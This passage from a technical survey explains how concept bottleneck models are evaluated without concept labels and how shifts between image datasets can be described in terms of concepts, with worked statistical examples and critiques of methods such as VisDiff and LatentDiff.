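Bottlenecks built from text do no better on the available evidence. Saralajew and colleagues cite an experiment by Jeon and colleagues in which deleting the part of the image that showed a concept left Label-free CBMs' scores for it at 87 to 90% of their original value. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what score an image without the concept would get. CLIP similarities, for instance, are usually well above zero even for such images. Comparing this result with the effect of deleting an unrelated region of the same size is more informative.

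### What can be measured without concept labels

Most datasets have neither concept labels nor outlines of parts. CBM-Bench, the set of measures by Alshami and colleagues, covers both situations.

Where outlines exist, the results agree with the audit. An attribution map estimates how much each pixel contributed to a concept score, and one measure is the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the outlined part. On Pascal-Part, a dataset of everyday objects, six bottlenecks trained on human labels scored between 6% and 7% with a standard attribution method. The average part in that dataset covers about 5% of the image, so a map spread evenly over the whole image would score almost as high. CBM-Bench also uses images of birds edited to replace one attribute with another. The models detected the new attribute only 28 to 34% of the time, which Alshami and colleagues describe as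 worse than chance.

Without labels, four properties remain measurable.

**Semantic coherence** measures whether a concept responds to similar-looking things in different images. For each image, the method averages DINOv2 features over the pixels, weighted by the attribution map, and scales the result to length 1. A concept's coherence is the average cosine similarity between these vectors over all pairs of images.

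**Visual polysemanticity** measures whether a concept mixes several distinct things. The method groups the same kind of vector for the 15 highest-scoring images into two to six clusters. If the clusters are separated by more than a chosen threshold, the concept counts as polysemantic. The model's score is the share of its concepts that are polysemantic, so lower is better.

**Output completeness** measures whether the prediction depends mainly on a few concepts. The method deletes concepts in order of their effect on the correct class and records how fast accuracy falls. This shows how the classifier uses the concepts, not whether they match the image.

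**Dictionary disentanglement** applies only to sparse autoencoders. For unit i, with dictionary vectors d_1, …, d_K scaled to length 1, it is

1 − (1 / (K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} max(0, d_i · d_j).

All three autoencoder models in the comparison scored close to 1, but such a score is easy to reach, because random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.99.

Alshami and colleagues applied the measures to five models that learn without concept labels. Discover-then-Name, MSAE and CFM use sparse autoencoders. MSAE and CFM have a "Matryoshka" design, in which smaller groups of units nested inside the dictionary must also rebuild the features. SALF-CBM prompts CLIP to score concepts in different regions of an image, and D-CBM clusters image segments. The table gives results on 5,000 everyday photographs from COCO, with a low threshold for calling a concept polysemantic.

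| Model | Polysemantic concepts (%) | Mean semantic coherence |
|---|---|---|
| CFM | 33.1 | 0.267 |
| D-CBM | 38.1 | 0.194 |
| MSAE | 39.5 | 0.349 |
| Discover-then-Name | 61.7 | 0.185 |
| SALF-CBM | 65.2 | 0.160 |

The two Matryoshka models did best overall. On three other datasets, they had the fewest polysemantic concepts at low thresholds, including when other encoders replaced DINOv2. The differences mostly shrank at stricter thresholds. Coherence was low for every model, though a low value may partly reflect a blurry attribution map rather than an incoherent concept.

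Alshami and colleagues checked the polysemanticity measure against human judgment by asking 45 people to rate 60 concepts. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.51, compared with 0.18 for an older measure in which a language model describes the highlighted regions. The 0.51 is encouraging but leaves a lot of disagreement. They report the 0.18 as statistically significant (p = 0.002), which is odd because a correlation that small normally wouldn't be significant with 60 concepts.

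None of the four measures uses the concepts' names, so a unit can be coherent and have a single visual meaning but still have the wrong name. Every explanation that mentions that unit will then be wrong. To find the error, someone has to check the name against the images or against existing human labels.

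## How can the difference between two sets of images be stated in concepts?

Concept scores can describe whole collections of images as well as single ones. For example, to compare the photographs used to train a model with those it now receives, someone can score every image in both sets for a fixed list of concepts, compare the two distributions of scores for each concept, and rank the concepts by how much the distributions differ. This requires no concept or class labels and produces a short list with entries such as "indoors: higher in the new set".

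Moayeri and colleagues used an aligned ResNet-50 to score images from ImageNet and ObjectNet for one concept, "indoors". ObjectNet's scores were generally higher, as expected for photographs taken in people's homes, and the difference was significant in a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. They suggest tracking a set of concepts over a stream of new images and automatically flagging any concept whose scores shift significantly.

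### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The test compares cumulative curves. Let F_A(s) be the fraction of images in set A with a score of s or less, and F_B(s) the same fraction for set B. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over s of |F_A(s) − F_B(s)|

In an invented example, four ImageNet photographs score 0.16, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.24 for "indoors", and four ObjectNet photographs score 0.21, 0.22, 0.25 and 0.26. Three of the four ImageNet photographs score 0.20 or less, but none of the ObjectNet photographs do, so the gap between the two proportions at 0.20 is 0.75. The gap is smaller at each of the other listed scores, so D = 0.75.

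*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes this test as one of the most common of its kind. It assumes no particular shape for the distributions, and it can also detect a change in spread, for example if a new set has more very high and very low scores but the same average. D doesn't show the direction of a change, which has to come from the averages or the histograms.

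The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets were random samples from the same distribution. In the example it is 0.23, so with four images a side even a gap of 75 percentage points could easily be chance. For large sets of n images each, a gap is significant at level α if, approximately,

D > √( ln(2/α) / n ).

With 50,000 images in each set and α = 0.05, the threshold is √(3.69 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0086, or about 0.9 percentage points. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, a gap of this size means their averages differ by only 0.02 standard deviations. A random image from the higher-scoring set would then score higher than a random image from the other set about 50.6% of the time.

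ObjectNet and the usual ImageNet test set each have 50,000 images. At that size, almost any two collections of photographs will differ significantly in their "indoors" scores, so the visible distance between the histograms is better evidence than the test result. Moayeri and colleagues give neither D nor the p-value in their main text. The formula also treats the images as independent, but fewer than 6,000 people took the ObjectNet photographs. Many of the photographs therefore probably show the same homes, and the real threshold should be somewhat higher.

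### Testing a thousand concepts

Testing each concept at the 5% level gives a false alarm for about 5% of the concepts that haven't changed, or about 50 in a bank of 1,000 unchanged concepts. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 1,000 concepts is tested at the 0.00005 level. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) uses the correction because it is simple and conservative.

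The table shows the smallest significant gap, in percentage points, according to the formula above.

| Images in each set | One concept | 1,000 concepts, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.2 | 32.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 50,000 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

With 100 images in each set, the correction can hide a fairly large change. With 50,000, it removes nearly all the false alarms, but a trivial gap of 1.5 points still counts as significant. A sensible procedure is therefore to discard the concepts that fail the corrected test and rank the rest by effect size, which measures how large the difference is rather than how sure we are that it exists. D can serve as the effect size, and so can AUROC if it is computed between the two sets instead of between images with and without a concept.

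Even then, the top of the list may be repetitive. If scores for "indoors" rise, scores for "inside a house" and "in a living room" will probably rise too, so three entries will describe the same change.

### What the "indoors" scores leave out

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned each worker a kind of room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three viewpoints to photograph from, and one of 50 rotations for the object. A worker might have had to lay a chair on its side in the kitchen and photograph it from above.

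The "indoors" histogram doesn't measure rotation or viewpoint, and it captures only part of the change in background, since all four rooms are indoors. Barbu and colleagues found that these properties affect the accuracy of a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, with gaps between the best and worst settings of about 15 percentage points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. Their method probably overstates the gaps somewhat, because it ranks the settings separately for each class before averaging, so chance differences add to the gaps. Adding "upside down" and "seen from above" to the list of concepts could help, but only if CLIP can score those phrases reliably.

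### A forerunner that used concept labels

Two years before the "indoors" histogram, Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *Failing Conceptually*, used a supervised concept bottleneck for the same purpose. Their method, Concept Bottleneck Shift Detection, builds on a technique from *Failing Loudly* (2018), which runs both sets of images through a classifier and tests whether its class outputs differ. The weakness of that technique is that a classifier may keep only the information it needs to tell the classes apart. Wijaya and colleagues instead trained a network on human concept labels and tested its output for each concept, with a Bonferroni correction in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov version. If at least one concept differs significantly, the method reports a shift. It then ranks the concepts by their concept shift score,

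CSS_i = t_i / Σ_l t_l,

where t_i is the test statistic for concept i.

One of Wijaya and colleagues' two datasets, dSprites, has simple drawings of squares, ellipses and hearts in different sizes, rotations and positions. The classifier's task was to identify the shape. When they changed the sizes, the technique based on class outputs mostly failed to detect this, presumably because the classifier could recognise a heart of any size. Concept Bottleneck Shift Detection detected the change and ranked "scale" first. When they moved the shapes, it ranked the horizontal and vertical positions highest. They call a change in an attribute such as size a "concept shift", which is not the term's usual meaning.

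The concept shift score is useful only for ranking concepts, because the scores always add up to 1. Five concepts with test statistics of 0.01 each get 0.2, and so do five with statistics of 0.5. Even the ranking can be misleading when the method uses definite predictions, such as "heart", instead of probabilities. It then relies on a chi-squared test, whose statistic tends to be larger for concepts with more possible values. If two sets don't differ, the average statistic is about 39 for a concept with 40 values, such as rotation, and 2 for one with three values, such as shape. Rotation would therefore usually rank far above shape when neither had changed.

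These drawings also came with exact labels for every concept. Even so, the network predicted rotation correctly only 52% of the time.

### Letting a model propose the differences

A fixed list can reveal only differences that someone thought to include. Zhu, Liang and Zou (2022), in *GSCLIP*, generate the candidates automatically. For two sets of cat photographs, their method works as follows:

1. Fill sentence templates with words from the dataset's annotations, and have the language model GPT-2 complete openings such as "a photo of a cat that". This gives thousands of candidates.
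2. Pair each candidate with its negation, such as "a photo of a cat with grass" and "a photo of a cat without grass". Encode both with CLIP and subtract one vector from the other to get a direction d.
3. For every image, with CLIP vector v, compute |v · d|.
4. Run a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, on the values from the two sets. Rank the candidates by p-value.

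The negation is a weak point because CLIP's text encoder often ignores negations, as Moayeri and colleagues observed when searching for images. Zhu and colleagues report that comparing the candidate with a plain "a photo of a cat" works about as well. The absolute value in step 3 is harder to justify because it discards the sign. If v · d is 0.02 for the images with grass and −0.02 for the others, both become 0.02 and the difference disappears.

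Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 100 pairs of image sets from MetaShift, a collection that groups photographs of the same object by context. There were 66 candidate sentences per object on average. The top-ranked sentence named one of the two contexts for 30% of pairs, and at least one of the top five did for 63%. Choosing at random would give about 3% and 15%. With GPT-2's candidates added, the figures were 28% and 46%, or 39% and 54% if synonyms count as correct.

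GSCLIP writes its candidates without looking at the images. VisDiff, which Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, bases them on captions:

1. **Caption.** Pick 20 random images from each set and have the model BLIP-2 write a caption for each.
2. **Propose.** Give GPT-4 both groups of captions and ask what distinguishes them. Repeat with new samples and pool the answers.
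3. **Rank.** Use CLIP to score every image in both sets for each proposal, and rank the proposals by AUROC. Drop any whose scores don't differ significantly in a t-test at the 5% level.

The ranking step is the same comparison of concept scores as before, but with a list written for these two sets.

To test VisDiff, Dunlap and colleagues had GPT-4 write 150 pairs of descriptions and collected 100 images from Bing for each description. One of the hardest pairs was people practising yoga in the mountains and people meditating there. On the 50 hardest pairs, VisDiff's first answer scored 61% on average, and the best of its first five scored 80%. GPT-4 marked the answers, giving half marks for a partial match, and its marks had a correlation of 0.80 with those of human raters. When yes-or-no judgements of each image by LLaVA replaced the continuous CLIP scores, the score for VisDiff's first answer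 fell to 38%.

Dunlap and colleagues also compared ImageNet with ImageNetV2, a newer test set whose makers tried to copy the original collection process. VisDiff's top description of ImageNetV2 was "photos taken from Instagram". Dunlap and colleagues suggest that this reflects the age of the photos, because all of ImageNet dates from before 2012, while part of ImageNetV2 dates from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram was growing quickly. This is plausible, but CLIP scores photographs only by their appearance, so it cannot confirm that they came from Instagram. The result for the class "horizontal bar" is more convincing. VisDiff proposed men's gymnastics events, and Dunlap and colleagues then found photographs from the 2012 Olympics among the images.

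Another of their comparisons shows that a top-ranked difference may be small. VisDiff reported that version 2 of the image generator Stable Diffusion produced more "vibrant and contrasting colors" than version 1. Dunlap and colleagues checked this by measuring colour saturation, which averaged 112.6 for version 2 and 110.5 for version 1, a difference of 2%. On a separate set of prompts, the difference was about 5% (98.0 compared with 93.5). Using separate prompts was a good precaution because the t-test is too lenient when the same images are used both to find a difference and to confirm it, especially if the sets are small and there are many proposals.

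### Rare differences

VisDiff works best when a difference affects most of the images. Suppose 5% of the photographs in one set show a surfboard and none in the other do. A random sample of 20 from the first set will contain one surfboard photograph on average, and none 36% of the time. Even if GPT-4 proposes "surfboard" and CLIP detects surfboards perfectly, the AUROC will be only 0.525, because the other 95% of the first set, like all of the second, shows no surfboard.

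Dunlap and colleagues also made the differences less clear-cut by swapping images between the sets. On the hard pairs, the score for VisDiff's first answer fell from 63% to 49% when each set was a 70/30 mixture of the two kinds of image. That drop is fairly small, but the share of each kind still differed by 40 percentage points between the sets.

Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) designed *LatentDiff* for rarer differences and much larger collections. It runs each image through CLIP once, then does most of the remaining work on the resulting vectors, in two branches.

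**Divergence per autoencoder unit.** The first branch runs the CLIP vectors through a sparse autoencoder. For unit j, it makes a histogram of activations in each set, π_A and π_B, and averages the two to get η. It then computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JSD_j = ½ KL(π_A ‖ η) + ½ KL(π_B ‖ η), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q).

This measure is 0 for identical histograms and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for histograms that don't overlap. The sign of the difference between the average activations shows which set has more of the concept. Flora and colleagues name the units much as Discover-then-Name does, from a list of 20,000 English words. They first remove the half of the units that respond least consistently to one kind of thing, and the tenth that are most active across both sets. In a comparison of dog photographs, this second filter should remove the units for "dog".

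The choice of divergence helps with rare concepts. Suppose one unit is active on 5% of the images in set A and none in set B, while another is active on 50% of A and 45% of B. If the histograms record only whether a unit is active, D is 0.05 for both units, but the divergence is about 0.018 for the first and 0.0013 for the second. The concept that is missing from one set therefore ranks much higher.

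**Density-ratio ranking.** The autoencoder may have no unit for the thing that differs. The other branch therefore looks for the most distinctive images before trying to describe them. It trains a small classifier to predict which set a CLIP vector h came from. If the sets are equally large and the classifier is accurate, its probability for set A is p_A(h) / (p_A(h) + p_B(h)), so its log-odds are

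f(h) = ln [ p_A(h) / p_B(h) ].

A probability of 0.9 means that such an image is nine times as common in A as in B. An ordinary dog photograph could come from either set and gets a value near 0, while a dog on a surfboard gets a high value if only A contains surfboards. BLIP-2 captions the ten most distinctive images from each side, and GPT-5-mini describes the difference between the two groups of captions. This is much like VisDiff, but with chosen images instead of random ones. On small sets the classifier could memorise individual images, which would make its choices arbitrary. Testing it on images it wasn't trained on would reveal this.

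### The Noisy-Diff benchmark

To create test cases, Flora and colleagues took all the COCO photographs of one kind of object, such as dogs, and picked two other objects, such as surfboards and motorcycles. They split the dog photographs that showed neither object between two sets, then added those with surfboards to one set and those with motorcycles to the other. They discarded photographs with all three. Across the test cases, the added photographs made up about 5% to 50% of the photographs of the first object. In the dog example, a perfect answer would be "surfboard" for one set and "motorcycle" for the other.

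The score is the cosine similarity between the reference word and the closest proposal, computed with a separate sentence encoder. The table gives averages over 15 pairs for each of six kinds of object.

| Method | Mean similarity to the reference word |
|---|---|
| VisDiff | 0.30 |
| GSCLIP, adapted to a list of 20,000 words | 0.47 |
| LatentDiff, density-ratio branch | 0.47 |
| LatentDiff, autoencoder branch | 0.55 |
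| LatentDiff, both branches | 0.68 |

The combined version uses three proposals from the autoencoder and two from the density-ratio branch. An appendix gives 0.62 for five proposals from the density-ratio branch alone, which would put it ahead of the autoencoder. The 0.47 may be based on fewer proposals. Either way, the two branches together do better than either one alone.

VisDiff also tended to do worse as the differing images became rarer (an average correlation of −0.23), while the autoencoder branch showed almost no trend (−0.01). The autoencoder branch took 0.96 hours for these comparisons, and VisDiff took 5.4 hours. On VisDiff's own benchmark, where nearly every image differs, the two methods scored about the same on the medium pairs (0.66 for the autoencoder branch and 0.65 for VisDiff) and the hard pairs (0.55 and 0.52). LatentDiff's advantage therefore seems to be mainly in finding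 rare differences.

A similarity of 0.55 is difficult to interpret. When one set showed dogs with horses and the other showed dogs with computers, the autoencoder branch proposed "pasture", which is sensible but scored only 0.58 because the reference word was "horse". A loosely related word can also score fairly well, especially when only the best of several proposals counts. On a stricter measure, LatentDiff included the exact reference word in its top five proposals 23.9% of the time, and GSCLIP did so 12.2% of the time. A user would therefore still have to look at the images to find out what had changed.

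Flora and colleagues also split ImageNet's training images into two halves of about 650,000 and removed a different group of classes from each. The missing groups had 6,500 to 30,000 images, or roughly 1% to 5% of a half. Running the images through CLIP took about ten hours on one graphics processor, and each comparison then took a few minutes. The mean similarity was 0.41. For a missing group called "building", the method proposed "builder", and for "protective cover" it proposed "armor".

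### Describing how to turn one set into the other

A ranked list shows which concepts differ, but not how much of the overall difference they account for. Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, measure this by describing a shift as a transport map, a rule T that moves each point of the source set so that the moved points resemble the target set. The simplest rule adds the difference between the two averages to every point. They propose two other kinds of rule that people can still read:

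- **A k-sparse map** changes only k of the dimensions, such as three words out of a vocabulary of 30,000.
- **A k-cluster map** divides the points into k groups and moves each group by its own fixed amount.

To judge a map, they use the squared Wasserstein distance, W². For two sets of equal size, this is the average squared distance between paired points when each source point has its own partner in the target set and the pairing makes the total as small as possible. The share of the shift that a map accounts for is

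PercentExplained = 1 − W²(moved source, target) / W²(source, target).

Suppose two source images score 0 and 2 for a concept and two target images score 3 and 7. The best pairing is 0 with 3 and 2 with 7, so W² = (9 + 25) / 2 = 17. The averages are 1 and 5, so the simplest map adds 4 to each source score, which gives 4 and 6. These are each 1 away from their targets because the map doesn't capture the wider spread of the target scores. The remaining W² is therefore 1, and the map explains 1 − 1/17, or about 94%, of the original W².

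Kulinski and Inouye applied k-sparse maps to online comments about women and about men. Adding "man" and "men" and removing "woman" explained 10.8% of the difference when the map could change each comment differently, but only 2.6% when it made the same change to every comment. Both maps left most of the difference in word use unexplained, even though a list of those three words would look like a good summary.

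They also used a k-cluster map to compare men and women in census data from 1994. On average, the women were 20% less likely to earn over $50,000. With four clusters, the largest difference was among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where nearly 100% of the men but only 38% of the women earned that much. Comparing only the averages would not have shown this. But the map pairs different people who resemble each other, so it doesn't show what would happen to anyone's income if only their sex were different.

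Adding and subtracting pixel values would explain very little about how two sets of images differ. Kulinski and Inouye suggested first converting images into a small number of meaningful dimensions, but considered this too difficult for complex real-world images at the time. They instead trained a network to redraw tissue images from one hospital in the style of another. Comparing the originals with the redrawn versions showed that each hospital stained its samples differently, but the viewer still has to put that difference into words. On photographs of celebrities, a similar network failed to turn people wearing hats into bald people.

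Concept scores could serve as the meaningful dimensions. A 3-sparse map might add 0.04 to every image's score for "indoors", add 0.02 for "cluttered" and subtract 0.03 for "grass". PercentExplained would then measure how much of the difference in scores these changes explain. Without a common scale, concepts with widely varying scores would dominate the distance. The percentage would also cover only the listed concepts. If the rotated chairs in ObjectNet left all the listed scores unchanged, a map could reach 100% without including rotation.

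## When is a concept-level account of a shift incomplete or wrong?

A list of shifted concepts can be wrong because the concept scores changed even though the content of the images did not. It can also be incomplete, because some changes in content don't affect the listed scores.

### More of the concept, or higher scores?

Let p be the prevalence of a concept, meaning the share of images that show it. If images with the concept have an average score of μ₁ and the others have an average of μ₀, the average over the whole set is

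m = p μ₁ + (1 − p) μ₀.

In an invented example, μ₁ is 0.26, μ₀ is 0.20 and 30% of the old images are indoors, so the average score is 0.218. The new set's average is 0.236. If μ₁ and μ₀ haven't changed, p must now be (0.236 − 0.20) / 0.06, or 60%, so indoor photographs have become twice as common. But the average would also be 0.236 if p were still 30% and every score were 0.018 higher, perhaps because a new camera takes brighter pictures. This second change is scoring drift. Because the gap between μ₁ and μ₀ is only 0.06, each 0.001 of drift changes the estimated prevalence by 1.7 percentage points.

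Writing the new values with a prime, the change in the average splits exactly into two parts:

m′ − m = (p′ − p)(μ₁ − μ₀) + [ p′(μ₁′ − μ₁) + (1 − p′)(μ₀′ − μ₀) ]

The first term is the change in prevalence, and the bracket is the drift. Comparing averages gives only their sum.

The shape of the histogram can sometimes distinguish a rise in prevalence from a uniform drift in scores. If images with and without the concept form two distinct humps, a rise in prevalence makes the upper hump bigger without moving either, whereas uniform drift moves both. This requires a score that separates the two groups very well. Two equally large bell curves of the same width merge into a single hump unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92. The RIVAL10 attributes averaged 0.8, so the shape would help little for a typical concept. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov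 test can't distinguish the two changes either, because it is sensitive to both.

A small labelled sample is more reliable. Suppose someone looks at 100 random images from the new set and counts those taken indoors. If the true share is 60%, the count will be between about 50 and 70 in 95% of samples, and if it is 30%, between about 20 and 40. Averaging the scores of the labelled images in each group also gives direct estimates of μ₁′ and μ₀′. This requires concept labels again, but only about a hundred for each concept in doubt.

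Another check, which needs no labels, is to score something that neither set contains, such as "a walrus". If its score has risen as much as the score for "indoors", drift is the more likely explanation. Subtracting that common rise from every concept's score corrects for drift only if all concepts drift equally.

### What corruption does to the scores

Some concepts drift more than others when images are noisy or blurred. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) ran clean and corrupted versions of each test image through three frozen bottlenecks. They used ten types of corruption, including noise, motion blur, fog, JPEG compression and dead pixels, at five levels of severity. The scene stays the same, so any change in the concept scores is drift, except when the corruption covers part of the scene.

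With Label-free CBM on ImageNet, the harshest level changed the top concept in 83% of images on average, and accuracy fell from 75% to 35%. Even the mildest JPEG compression changed the top concept in 55% of images. The top concept can change very easily because many of the 4,589 concepts are near-synonyms, but the ranking as a whole also changed, and its correlation with the clean ranking was only 0.48 at the harshest level.

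Zhang and colleagues conclude that corruption largely preserves the direction of CLIP's image vectors and mainly damages the concept scores, but the difference is smaller than this suggests. At the harshest level, the clean and corrupted vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.72, an angle of about 44 degrees. Before standardisation, Label-free CBM's scores are a linear function of these vectors, so they can't change unless the vectors do.

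The drift also varied from concept to concept. In DCBM, a bottleneck whose concepts are clusters of image crops instead of phrases, most scores moved by about 0.05 and the most fragile by up to 0.12. These are averages of absolute changes, so rises and falls would partly cancel in a comparison of two sets. The same concepts tended to be fragile under every type of corruption, so they can be identified in advance. When Zhang and colleagues removed the most fragile 22 to 41% of concepts and retrained the final layer, accuracy on moderately corrupted ImageNet images rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points. Removing the same number at random lowered it.

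The same measurement could serve as a baseline for shift explanations. Someone would corrupt the old images, record how far each concept's average moves, and trust a change in the new set only if it is clearly larger than that. This baseline covers only the corruptions someone thinks to simulate, and Zhang and colleagues tested only synthetic ones, with a single CLIP model.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *From Inference to Adaptation*, found that the comparison between images and text is especially fragile. They ranked similarities before and after corrupting CIFAR-10 images in 15 ways. The ranking of image-text similarities changed more than the ranking of similarities between images, and the difference grew with severity. A simple model suggests why. Suppose a corruption adds the same vector e to every image vector. Distances between images don't change, but an image's score for the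 text vector t becomes

(v + e) · t = v · t + e · t.

As in the brighter camera example, every image's score for that concept moves by e · t, and the amount differs between concepts. Real corruption doesn't move all images identically, but any part of the movement that they share has this effect.

The loss of accuracy can be large. Yu and colleagues tested plain CLIP on ImageNet's classes at the highest severity of image corruption. Its accuracy averaged 24.5%, ranging from 11.4% with Gaussian noise to 54.4% with altered brightness. Zhang and colleagues report 68.3% for a CLIP model of the same size on clean images.

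Corruption can also shrink the gap between μ₁ and μ₀. *Mint* (2025) reports that CLIP's vectors for corrupted images become more alike, whether or not the images belong to the same class, and calls this "variance collapse". If the averages in the earlier example moved to 0.24 and 0.22, the overall average would rise from 0.218 to 0.226 with prevalence unchanged at 30%, so the comparison would wrongly show an increase. Doubling the prevalence would then add only another 0.006, which would understate a real increase.

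### Aligners on unfamiliar images

An aligned encoder has another source of drift, because the aligner is the best affine map only for the images used to fit it, and the true relation between two encoders' features is probably not exactly affine. Suppose one CLIP entry equals z², where z is a feature of the other encoder, and z is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the fitting images. The best straight-line fit is z − 1/6, which is off by at most 1/6 in that range. For a new image with z = 2, it predicts 1.83, but the correct value is 4.

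*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* shows a similar failure for concept vectors fitted to labelled examples. Each test image showed a single shape with a colour and a texture. Vectors fitted to pictures that showed the same concepts but looked different identified 98% of concepts correctly on other pictures of that kind, but only 77% on the test images.

The same paper adapts a bound from earlier theory. Leaving aside terms for sample size and for how well any single rule could do on both sets,

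error on new images ≤ error on fitting images + ½ d, with d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε).

ε is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell the images used for fitting from the new ones. If the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and d is 0. If it is wrong 10% of the time, ½ d is 0.8, and the bound allows almost any error. d was more useful than the bound because it correlated with the actual errors at above 0.9 across pairs drawn from four synthetic image sets. Computing d requires no concept labels for the new images.

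For explaining a shift, however, d has an obvious drawback. The two sets differ by assumption, so a high value can't distinguish a real change in content from a failing aligner. A more direct check is to run a sample of new images through CLIP's own image encoder as well. For concept t, the average of

(Wᵀz + b − v) · t

over those images is the drift that the aligner adds, before the division by vector lengths. A least-squares fit with a constant term makes this average zero on the fitting images, so a clearly non-zero value on the new ones points to the aligner. Moayeri and colleagues fitted their aligner on ImageNet alone, so some of the "indoors" shift they found in ObjectNet could be error of this kind, though most of it is probably real. The check doesn't cover drift in CLIP itself.

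### Changed combinations

Comparing one concept at a time can miss a change even when the scores are accurate. The table gives the percentage of images in two invented sets.

| Content | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 45 | 5 |
| Cow without grass | 5 | 45 |
| Grass without cow | 5 | 45 |
| Neither | 45 | 5 |

Half the images in each set show a cow and half show grass. If the scores are accurate, both histograms stay the same, and testing either concept alone detects no shift. Yet a classifier that has learned "grass means cow, no grass means no cow" falls from 90% accuracy to 10%. The autoencoder branch of LatentDiff would also miss this shift, because it compares one unit at a time.

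One remedy is to test pairs of concepts. If both scores are standardised, their product is positive when the two concepts are both present or both absent. In the example, it is positive for 90% of the old images and 10% of the new ones. A list of 1,000 concepts has 499,500 pairs, but with 1,000 images in each set, correcting for that many tests raises the smallest significant gap only from 10.3 percentage points for single concepts to about 13.0 for pairs. Interpreting the results is a bigger difficulty, because one change in the data may alter thousands of pairs.

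Adding the phrase "a cow on grass" to the list seems simpler. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) gives a reason for caution, because a bag-of-words model registers which words occur but not how they fit together. If the score for the phrase were the sum of the scores for "cow" and "grass", its average would be the same in both sets, so comparing averages would miss the change. The histogram would still change, because most old images have both things or neither, while most new ones have exactly one, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would detect this.

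Even that test would miss some changes. If the old set has red cars beside blue houses and the new one has blue cars beside red houses, the same four words describe both sets. The paper's partial remedy is to apply a learned linear map to CLIP's text vectors. After this step, images matched their true captions notably better than they matched rearranged versions of those captions. This suggests that CLIP's vectors hold some of the missing information, but that plain cosine similarity doesn't use it.

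### Differences without a name

A new image set may differ in sensor noise, compression or fine texture, which people rarely have words for and often can't see. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features of 47 frozen encoders retain traces of such differences. They compressed ImageNet images at six JPEG levels and trained a linear classifier to recognise the level from the features. With image-text models such as CLIP, accuracy could exceed 80%, and it could also do so for three levels of sharpening and three of resizing.

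An image's embedding can also carry traces of the camera that took it. Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95% of each photograph so that the classifier could hardly use its content. With every image-text model, the classifier still identified the camera's maker from nine candidates more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. In a separate test on whole photographs, about 70% of an image's ten nearest neighbors in one CLIP model's embedding space came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 53% to 59% for the other encoders in that test.

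Traces of image processing can also change class predictions. Ramos and colleagues found that a nearest-neighbour classifier may match images by how they were processed instead of by the objects in them. Image-text models were the most sensitive, which is a problem for methods that compute every concept score in CLIP's space.

Adding "a noisy photo" to the concept list may not be enough. *Uniformity First* (2025) found that prompts describing the corruption did not recover the accuracy lost on corrupted ImageNet images, and concluded that CLIP can't adequately represent concepts related to image quality. The results of Ramos and colleagues suggest a narrower explanation, at least for mild processing, which is that the image vectors contain the information but the text vectors aren't aligned with it.

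Training two classifiers to tell the two datasets apart, one on the full features and one on the concept scores, can show how much a concept list leaves out. If the first is right 95% of the time and the second 70%, the list misses much of the difference. This test only works with a short list, because a few hundred scores, even for random words, can carry most of the information in the features.

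Finding the missing difference is harder. Flora and colleagues' density-ratio branch could pick out the affected images, but a caption of those images is unlikely to mention the compression level. Camera models and settings recorded in the image files may help more, although most datasets don't include them.

### When the named concept is a bystander

If photographs of the sea become more common, scores for "boat" may rise along with those for "water". There may be more boats, or the model may give water a high "boat" score whether or not a boat is present. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* uses this example to distinguish systematic errors from random ones. In its experiments, a bottleneck trained on concept labels still identified 98% of concepts correctly after a random quarter of the labels had been flipped. When CLIP supplied the labels, the figure was 56%,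 because CLIP's errors were correlated with the encoder's features and did not cancel out. The images were drawings of simple shapes, so CLIP may do better on photographs.

Comparing images with similar "water" scores helps to identify concepts whose scores rose only because of water. Suppose that in the old set, "boat" scores rise by 0.5 for every 1-point rise in "water" scores. If the average "water" score is 0.020 higher in the new set, the average "boat" score should be 0.010 higher even if the model reacts only to water. If it is 0.016 higher, the remaining 0.006 needs another explanation.

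This adjustment can also mislead, because if the new set contains more harbours, the adjustment removes part of a real increase in boats. Adjusting "water" for "boat" instead could make it seem that the "water" score rose only because of the boats. When two concepts nearly always appear together, you can't tell from the scores alone which one the model reacts to. Covering the water in some photographs and scoring them again would give better evidence, as would counting the boats in a small sample.

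### Good overall fit, bad explanations for groups

A summary of a shift can be true of the whole dataset but false for every class in it. Suppose chairs make up 20% of the old photographs and trucks 80%, and the new set reverses these shares. Indoor photographs fall from 90% to 80% of the chairs and from 10% to 5% of the trucks, but rise from 26% to 65% of the whole set because most photographs now show chairs. Comparing concept scores within each class would reveal the declines, but this requires class labels or reliable predictions of them.

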